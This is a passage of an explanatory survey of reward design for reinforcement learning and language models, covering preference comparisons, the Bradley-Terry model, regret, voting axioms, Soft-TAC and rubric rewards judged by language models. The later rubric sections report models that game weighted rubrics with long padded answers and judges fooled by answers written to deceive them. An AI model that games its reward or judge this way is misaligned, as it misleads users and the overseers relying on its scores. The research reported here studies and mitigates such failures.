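The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.042, so if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would arise about 4% of the time. Recalculating the p-value from the individual results gives the same figure. A two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more person in the group without the score had succeeded, even the one-sided figure would have been about 0.13. The study is a reason to run a larger one, but it can't show how much the score helps.

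The same data suggest that designers shouldn't set a pass mark at a particular score. A reward that scored 0.68 never led to a landing on the pad, while one that scored 0.62 led to a landing every time. The three rewards that scored 0.75 or more had success rates of 0.60, 0.99 and 1.00, which is encouraging but again based on very few cases.

Participants who saw the score rated the work about 30% less demanding, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not see it. Because tuning still took so much work, the researchers developed Soft-TAC, a version of the score that a program can maximise to find the weights automatically.

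### Stating a goal instead of a reward

People who know what they want from a robot often have no training in reinforcement learning, so letting them state a goal instead of a reward seems natural. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested whether this helps. They showed 15 people videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, participants described the task both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by giving points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true.

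| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that showed when facts stopped being true, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, suitcase task, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, people writing goals often listed facts that were true only partway through the task. They might include "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, and no final state could satisfy such a list. A reward that gives points for picking up the suitcase can still be achieved. Once the videos showed when each fact stopped being true, people did about equally well with goals and rewards.

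The participants still preferred goals. In the main study, they took an average of 82 seconds to state a goal and 149 to write a reward, and 87% found goals easier. The results show that people can find a format easier without making fewer mistakes in it. But the two follow-up studies were small, and all the tasks were simple, with six or seven facts and no randomness, so the results don't show that untrained people could write a reward for driving in traffic.

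In the reverse task, a separate group of 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Picking one of three videos is easier than writing a specification, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. Even so, the results suggest a simple check for small tasks. Before training, the designer can show the reward and a few possible behaviours to the people who will live with the robot, and ask which behaviour they expect it to produce. If they pick one that doesn't have the highest return, either they have misunderstood the reward or the designer has misunderstood what they want.

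## Scoring outcomes by comparison when the features cannot be named

Fitting weights requires a list of features, and for some tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of a robot's sensor readings. People can still recognize a well-scrambled egg, and they can usually say which of two attempts is better, even if they could not control the robot's joints themselves or explain their choice.

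People could also give each attempt a mark out of ten, but they would have to keep to the same scale throughout. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. For simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores as training data, even when the scores were exact, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

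### From choices to numbers

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects choices to numbers. If outcomes A and B have returns R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

= 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))) )

If A has a return of 5 and B has a return of 3, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

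The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns, so returns of 105 and 103 also give 88%. Doubling the original returns from 5 and 3 to 10 and 6 raises the figure to 98%. Doubling every return changes nothing when an agent trains on a reward, but in this formula the scale of the returns also represents how reliably people pick the better outcome.

The formula can also be used to calculate the gap between two scores from how often people prefer one outcome to the other. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, A scores about 2 above B. If they prefer B to C 73% of the time, B scores about 1 above C. A should therefore score about 3 above C, and people should prefer A to C 95% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

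A reward model is trained to predict such scores for outcomes it has not seen. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model predicts 88% for A, the loss is 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. If everyone always prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between A's and B's rewards grows, so training also needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

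### Comparing, fitting and training in a loop

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but on small problems and usually with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with a neural network that takes the agent's observations and actions as input, and most later methods descend from theirs. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
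2. A program picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare each pair. The program trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

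Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task, without receiving the true reward, nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

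Those tasks already had rewards, so the researchers could measure success. To test a goal with no reward, they taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. They answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg. The evidence for these behaviours is video, since there was no score to check them against.

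When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model covered only the agent's clumsy early behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct the reward model as the agent reaches new situations.

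### How language models use the method

For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A person ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave six comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it.

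Learning rewards from comparisons in this way is still standard. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, call learning from human preferences the dominant way to align language models with human values, and say that developers typically fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Muslimani and colleagues report that most work on learning rewards from preferences, including work in robotics and games, closely follows the 2017 design.

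### The linear reward returns

A reward model for text usually starts as a language model with its last layer removed. The remaining layers convert a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, φ. A new final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward, θ · φ, where θ is the list of weights. This has the same form as the delivery robot's reward, except that training produced the features and nobody has named them.

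Theoretical guarantees often rely on this form. Zhu and colleagues prove that with d features and n comparisons, the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ* satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The left side is the typical error (the root mean square) in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that people compared. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The proof requires that:

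- the features are known and stay fixed while the weights are fitted;
- the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of them;
- the features and the weights have limited size;
- people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

The bound loosens quickly as the size limits grow. If every feature vector has length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, C is proportional to 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB). Raising LB from 2 to 5 makes the bound about 16 times looser. This happens because nearly everyone picks a response that is far better than the other, so the answers give little information about how much better it is.

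A reward model that is accurate on the compared pairs can still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which an agent that picks the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. The risk comes from options that people rarely compare. Suppose the fitted reward is 2 for a familiar response, give or take 0.2, and 3 for an unfamiliar one, give or take 2.5. An agent that chooses the highest estimate selects the unfamiliar response. Zhu and colleagues instead use the lowest plausible reward, which is 1.8 for the familiar response and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one. They prove that the loss then shrinks as comparisons accumulate, provided that the comparisons cover the kinds of response the best policy would give. Developers get a similar effect by penalising a language model for moving too far from its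 original behaviour.

The requirement that the features are fixed often fails in practice. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's training could also change the features, φ. The second requirement is hard to check because it concerns features that nobody can read. If φ gives two responses the same numbers, no choice of weights can give them different scores, even if one response contains a serious error.

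A weighted sum can rule out most rankings even when the responses have different feature values. Nasipuri and colleagues place three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A weight can only rank them in that order or in reverse, so it can't produce the other four of the six possible rankings, including the two that put the middle response first. The hot soup example has the same problem, but here a designer can't fix it by adding a curve to the feature without knowing what the feature measures.

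### Does a comparison measure reward or regret?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip contains more reward because only the second includes damage, but most people would prefer the second.

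Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results:

regret = V*(start) − ( rewards in the clip + V*(end) )

Here V* is the return that the best policy would get from that point on. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal and starts five steps away. Two clips each show two steps:

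| Clip | Rewards in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

People should split evenly if they judge by reward, but the formula predicts that 98% will prefer the first clip if they judge by regret.

To find out which model fits better, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 when they predicted the preferences from reward and 0.57 when they used regret, while guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean that the two models gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 54% and 57%. Regret fit better, but most of the variation in people's choices remained unexplained. Learning from regret produced near-optimal agents more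 often than learning from reward when the set of preferences was small, and both always produced them when it was large.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Adding a constant to every step's reward can teach an agent never to finish its task. Answers based on regret can reveal that constant because it changes which actions are optimal, whereas answers based on reward can't, because the difference in total reward between clips of equal length stays the same.

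Perfectly consistent answers cause a different problem, because they show which outcomes are better but not by how much. Suppose a safe choice earns 0 and a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Someone who judges by reward will always rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A moderate amount of inconsistency is useful because how often one outcome is preferred to another then shows how far apart they are.

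The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they know little about the task. It also implies that they would prefer a wise decision that turned out badly to buying a winning lottery ticket. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether designers can influence which standard people use. Teaching people to calculate either reward or regret brought their answers closer to the standard they were taught. When they then moved to an unfamiliar game, the reward training still had an effect but the regret training did not, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant only in some settings.

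Whether people judge by reward or by regret matters less for most language models, because training treats a whole response as one step. It could matter more when people compare an agent's work over many steps. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people judge by regret but the program is written as if they judged by reward. The number the program learns for each action then measures how far that action falls short of the best one available.

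### When people disagree

Some disagreement is random error, but people also want different things. Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But B wins seven of its ten pairwise votes and A only six, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. A Borda count, which gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it, would produce the same ranking, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes. The result is defensible, since B is everyone's first or second choice, but a developer may not realise that fitting a reward model involves choosing a voting rule.

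The fitted model does not capture circular majorities, like those of the three managers who wanted a fast, careful or cheap robot. Each option wins three of its six votes, so all three get the same reward. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although the managers voted two to one on each.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward fitted to people's comparisons can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. Their result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses, and it holds when people compare every pair equally often.

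For example, three quarters of people might value two features with weights (1, 10), and the rest with weights (−10, 1). The best Bradley-Terry fit to their comparisons of responses A to D then gives weights of about (0.55, 0.30).

| Response | Features | Value to the 75% | Value to the 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 12 | −19 | 1.40 |
| B | (1, 1) | 11 | −9 | 0.85 |
| C | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.0055 |
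| D | (0, 0.01) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| E (new) | (10, 0) | 10 | −100 | 5.5 |
| F (new) | (0, 10) | 100 | 10 | 3.0 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted reward ranks C higher. The comparisons with A and B mostly determine the weights because those responses are far apart, while C and D are too similar for their unanimous result to have much influence. The mistake becomes serious when an agent produces responses E and F, which differ in the same direction as C and D but a thousand times as much. Training would select E even though everyone strongly prefers F.

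Ge and colleagues' proof also uses nearly identical responses, so it shows that such failures can happen but not that they are common. They designed a different voting rule whose ranking always agrees with unanimous preferences, and also with majority preferences whenever a linear reward can match them all. The rule assumes that each person's ranking comes from a linear reward.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption. They let each response's reward differ from the weighted sum by its own correction, and find the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous preferences and as many majority ones as possible. This total measures how far the group's preferences are from fitting a weighted sum. New responses have no corrections, so a developer can score them only with the weights. On one set of real preferences, weights fitted with this limit in mind violated unanimous or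 majority preferences 16% less often than weights fitted the usual way.

### A loss that gives up on some answers

People also make mistakes, and when a mistaken answer contradicts a confident prediction by the model, the cross-entropy loss can be very large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never gives any answer a probability below 5%.

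Muslimani and colleagues take a different approach with Soft-TAC, which turns the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient into a loss:

loss = 1 − average of tanh( α × (return of the preferred run − return of the other) )

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. A loss's pull is its slope, which determines how strongly a comparison changes the model. With α at 1, the two losses compare as follows.

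| Preferred run's lead | Cross-entropy loss | Its pull | Soft-TAC loss | Its pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |

Cross-entropy training is influenced most by the human answers that the model gets most wrong, while Soft-TAC gives those answers almost no influence. Reducing their influence helps when the answers are mistakes or when people had reasons that the features can't express, but it is risky when the person is right and the model is badly wrong. For example, if a reward scores a crash far above a parked car, the one comparison that shows the error would barely change the reward.

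Muslimani and colleagues prove that random errors don't change which reward minimises the Soft-TAC loss, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof applies as α grows without limit, when the loss counts disagreements. Gradient descent can't minimise a count, so in practice α has to be finite, and the guarantee is then only approximate.

They tested Soft-TAC against plain cross-entropy in three simulated tasks and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7:

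| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher | Return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | Return (higher is better) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Cars that failed to finish a lap, of 552 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

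In the first three tasks, the differences between the two losses were not statistically significant. The gap between either loss and the standard reward was much larger, so the choice of loss was not the main obstacle there.

The racing results were significant, but racing was a much simpler test of learning. The program fitted a single weight, on progress along the track, and the 1,429 "preferences" came from comparing lap times. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 because the preferences it couldn't fit cancelled out the ones it could. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0 because the preferences it couldn't fit had no effect. In further tests with two weights, Soft-TAC produced clearly different aggressive and timid driving styles. The aggressive drivers collided and left the track more often than drivers trained on the game's default reward, and they didn't finish in a significantly better place.

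### A model that writes the rewards

Comparisons can also help to choose between written rewards. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built a system that starts from one sentence. The main goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round has five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the goal and a list of the game's variables. It writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler parts, and chooses the weights.
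2. A filter scores these rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, using preferences from earlier rounds, and keeps the best five.
3. Reinforcement learning trains one agent on each remaining reward.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of agents using race data and video. A Bradley-Terry fit turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and describes what to improve. The language model receives this advice, the winning reward and its training record for the next round.

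After four rounds, the researchers trained with the winning reward for longer and compared the result with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long time. In each race, the agent started in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

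| System | Valid agents | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average | Best agent's distance behind first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, with human advice | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system with AI advice instead of human | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The best agents beat GT Sophy, though most runs of the system did not. Human advice made the biggest difference to how well agents followed the rules. Without it, only three agents in ten met the limits on collisions and leaving the track, even though the stated goal included sportsmanship.

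The vision-language model judged pairs reasonably well. Its choices matched those of people familiar with the game on 74% of pairs, and those people agreed with each other on 79%. Its agreement with them fell to 63% when it was given only video, so it relied heavily on the race data. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict which rewards would do well, and each run collected ten per round.

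The generated rewards also differed less than they appeared to. When the researchers retuned the weights, almost all of the rewards could closely reproduce the best one. The language model had found good features every time but had guessed the weights, which accounted for most of the difference in quality. An obvious next step would be to fit the weights to preferences. For two unusual goals, driving in reverse and drifting as much as possible, a single run was enough to get the behaviour people wanted.

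### Comparing with a professional's work

Ranking agents against each other can't show whether any of them is good enough, because the best of five bad drivers still ranks first. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI agents' work with a fixed standard. The agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which judges consider the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

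Judges can make this comparison for a very wide range of projects without listing what makes each one good. But every project needs a finished professional version, so the method suits evaluation better than training, where an agent may need a score for many thousands of attempts. A near miss and a useless result also count the same in the percentage, so a developer can't use it to see how far the agent fell short on the remaining 58.7% of projects.

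## Scoring outcomes with rubrics and model judges

Rubrics, an idea from education, divide quality into separate criteria, so they can show where a piece of work falls short. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

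To train a language model with an atomic rubric, developers repeat these steps for many prompts:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight.
2. The model in training answers the prompt several times.
3. A model judge, which is another language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer.
4. A formula combines the marks into one reward.
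5. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

For the last step, many researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It subtracts the average reward for a prompt's answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### From a reference answer to a reward

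Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this method on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Writing that many rubrics by hand would have been expensive, so they gave each question and a reference answer to a language model, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. They asked it for 7 to 20 criteria in four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Weight | Share of the medical criteria |
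|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks | 1.0 | 30.7% |
| Important | Key reasoning and completeness | 0.7 | 34.1% |
| Optional | Style and extra depth | 0.3 | 22.1% |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes to avoid | 0.9 | 13.1% |

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the 150-unit recommendation), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that applied the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommended all 780 units at once, about five times the recommended dose, could still meet one essential and one important criterion, for a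 reward of 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32.

Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its category labels and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 16 answers per prompt. They compared the rubrics with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a judge that rated them against the reference answer, and four generic criteria applied to every prompt. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, as the medical test and GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, as the science test.

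Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The generic criteria did worse because they didn't cover what each prompt required. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the medical gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. The science gain doesn't have this problem because each question has a known correct option.

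A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

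Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the plain rating, and turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2. The rubric's categories mattered less than one might expect from their names. In a further test, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

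### A weighted rubric is a linear reward

Let c be the list of marks, with 1 for each criterion met and 0 for each one missed. The explicit reward is:

r = w · c / (sum of the weights)

A weighted rubric score is a linear reward whose features are a judge's answers to questions about the text. People can read these features, unlike the ones inside a reward model. But the weighted sum still assumes that the criteria satisfy additive independence, and for many tasks they don't.

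Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion worth 5 and six optional ones worth 1 each. An answer that misses the essential point but meets all the optional ones scores 6/11. An answer that meets only the essential point scores 5/11. Here is how some possible repairs would score the same two answers:

| Rule | Misses the essential point, meets the other six | Meets only the essential point |
|---|---|---|
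| Weighted sum | 6/11 | 5/11 |
| Subtract 5 if the essential point is missing | 1/11 | 5/11 |
| Gate: score 0 if the essential point is missing | 0 | 5/11 |
| Two groups, each counted only if complete | 3/11 | 0 |

The penalty ranks the two answers correctly, but it has the same effect as raising the essential weight from 5 to 10. With eleven optional criteria instead of six, the wrong answer would again score higher. The gate prevents this for any number of optional criteria.

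In the last row, the first group contains the essential criterion and three optional ones, and the second contains the remaining three. The wrong answer scores 3 points from the second group, while the answer that gets the essential point right scores 0 because it does not meet every criterion in the first group.

Gates also make it harder for a model to learn a difficult criterion. If the model meets the essential criterion in one answer out of ten, then all eight answers to a prompt will miss it 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. When that happens, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

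### Changing only how the marks combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares several of these rules in an experiment on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training never used the appropriateness criteria. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both measures.

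| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups that must be complete, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

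The weighted sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained this way replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The last row is the paper's own method, ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, then rewrites each group as one description. Each description ends with a failure clause naming something that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The model in this row answered the same message in 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

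Every change to how the marks were combined helped, but changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly did. The simplest change, using one overall score, worked about as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that implicit aggregation did best. These changes only partly fixed the problem, because every trained model in the table still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds points across its groups, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

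The pattern also varied by subject. In science, overall scoring and grouping with the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. In writing, the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why.

They also found a way to spot the fault before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how each reward changed:

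| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning raised each reward by about 1 point, so a change of that size is weak evidence that an answer got better or worse. Deleting the key advice lowered the weighted-sum reward by no more than about 1 point. A designer can use a few hundred answers to run the same test on any rubric.

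Other researchers adjust individual criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) links criteria in a graph so that a criterion can lose credit when one it depends on fails. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for agent safety, gives the whole dimension a penalty score when the agent breaks a strict rule.

Criteria with equal weights can also affect the total unequally when the judge gives graded marks. Suppose a judge marks two equally weighted criteria, giving 0.9 when an answer cites its sources and 0.1 when it doesn't, but 0.6 when the tone is kind and 0.4 when it isn't. Citing sources then raises the total by 0.8, and a kind tone raises it by only 0.2. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem and proposes passing each mark through a nonlinear clipping function before adding the marks.

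### Using a program for the criteria it can check

A question about a picture may have a final answer that a program can check, along with reasoning that needs judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program or a judge to score each criterion, depending on whether it is checkable. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge marks the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

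The researchers hide the correct value from the extracting model, which might otherwise copy it. They also hide the picture from both models, because a judge that can see it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave one.

They trained a vision-language model on three datasets and averaged its scores on 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Reward from checking the final answer | Reward from the combined rubric |
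|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are modest but consistent. For both methods, the researchers reported the version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates both sets of results. The comparison also changed both the criteria and how they combine, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

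A separate test shows why the programs and the hiding matter. Yu and colleagues gave their scoring model ordinary answers and deliberately faulty ones, then measured how often it wrongly gave credit to the faulty ones:

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, answers written to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
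| With nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the difference. Training can reinforce these mistakes, because a model that happens to get undeserved credit for an answer will produce more like it.

### A hundred expert judgements for a search agent

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained an agent that rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria:

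- The query keeps what the user wants to know (weight 0.35).
- It keeps key names, numbers and dates (0.25).
- It adds terms that narrow the search (0.25).
- It is a clean single line (0.15).

A judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The researchers check its scores against expert grades before training, then mix the rubric score with a score for how highly the search engine ranks passages that contain the answer:

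R = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

| Reward | Answer in the top three passages | Prompts with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% | 43.9% to 44.6% |

The last column shows how often eight rewrites of the same question received different rewards, since GRPO needs those differences to learn. The graded retrieval score mostly fixed the problem of identical rewards, but searching with the rewrites still worked no better than searching with the original question. Adding the rubric made the searches better, and the result hardly changed whether the rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward.

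The paper's headline gain of up to 6 points is over the pass-or-fail reward, which did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. The gain over the original questions was about 2 points. Bansal and colleagues intended the method for financial services, but they tested it on public general-knowledge questions with known answers. The experiment shows that a small amount of expert judgement can improve a checkable reward, but not that a rubric can replace such a reward when nobody knows the answer.

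### Criteria written for each pair of answers

A rubric written in advance may not cover the differences between two particular answers. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes new criteria for each pair. It lists the main differences between the answers, writes weighted criteria about them by following a general guide called a meta-rubric, and scores the first answer against the second from −2 to 2 on each criterion.

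Suppose the first answer is slightly more accurate (+1, weight 3), much less clear (−2, weight 2) and much warmer in tone (+2, weight 1). Its score is:

(3 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 2) / 6 = 0.17

The first answer scores slightly higher. The score is still a weighted sum, so several small advantages can outweigh one serious fault. Jia and colleagues therefore add programmatic checks for requirements such as length and format. These checks can act as gates or as bonuses and penalties.

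On four benchmarks of human preferences and correct answers, the system chose the better answer 89.4% of the time on average, compared with 84.3% for the best conventional reward model. A version that scored each answer separately reached 86.1%. The researchers improved the guide by automated search, testing each draft against about 2,000 human preferences. This raised the system's accuracy on one benchmark from 85.4% with the first draft to 90.7% with the final one.

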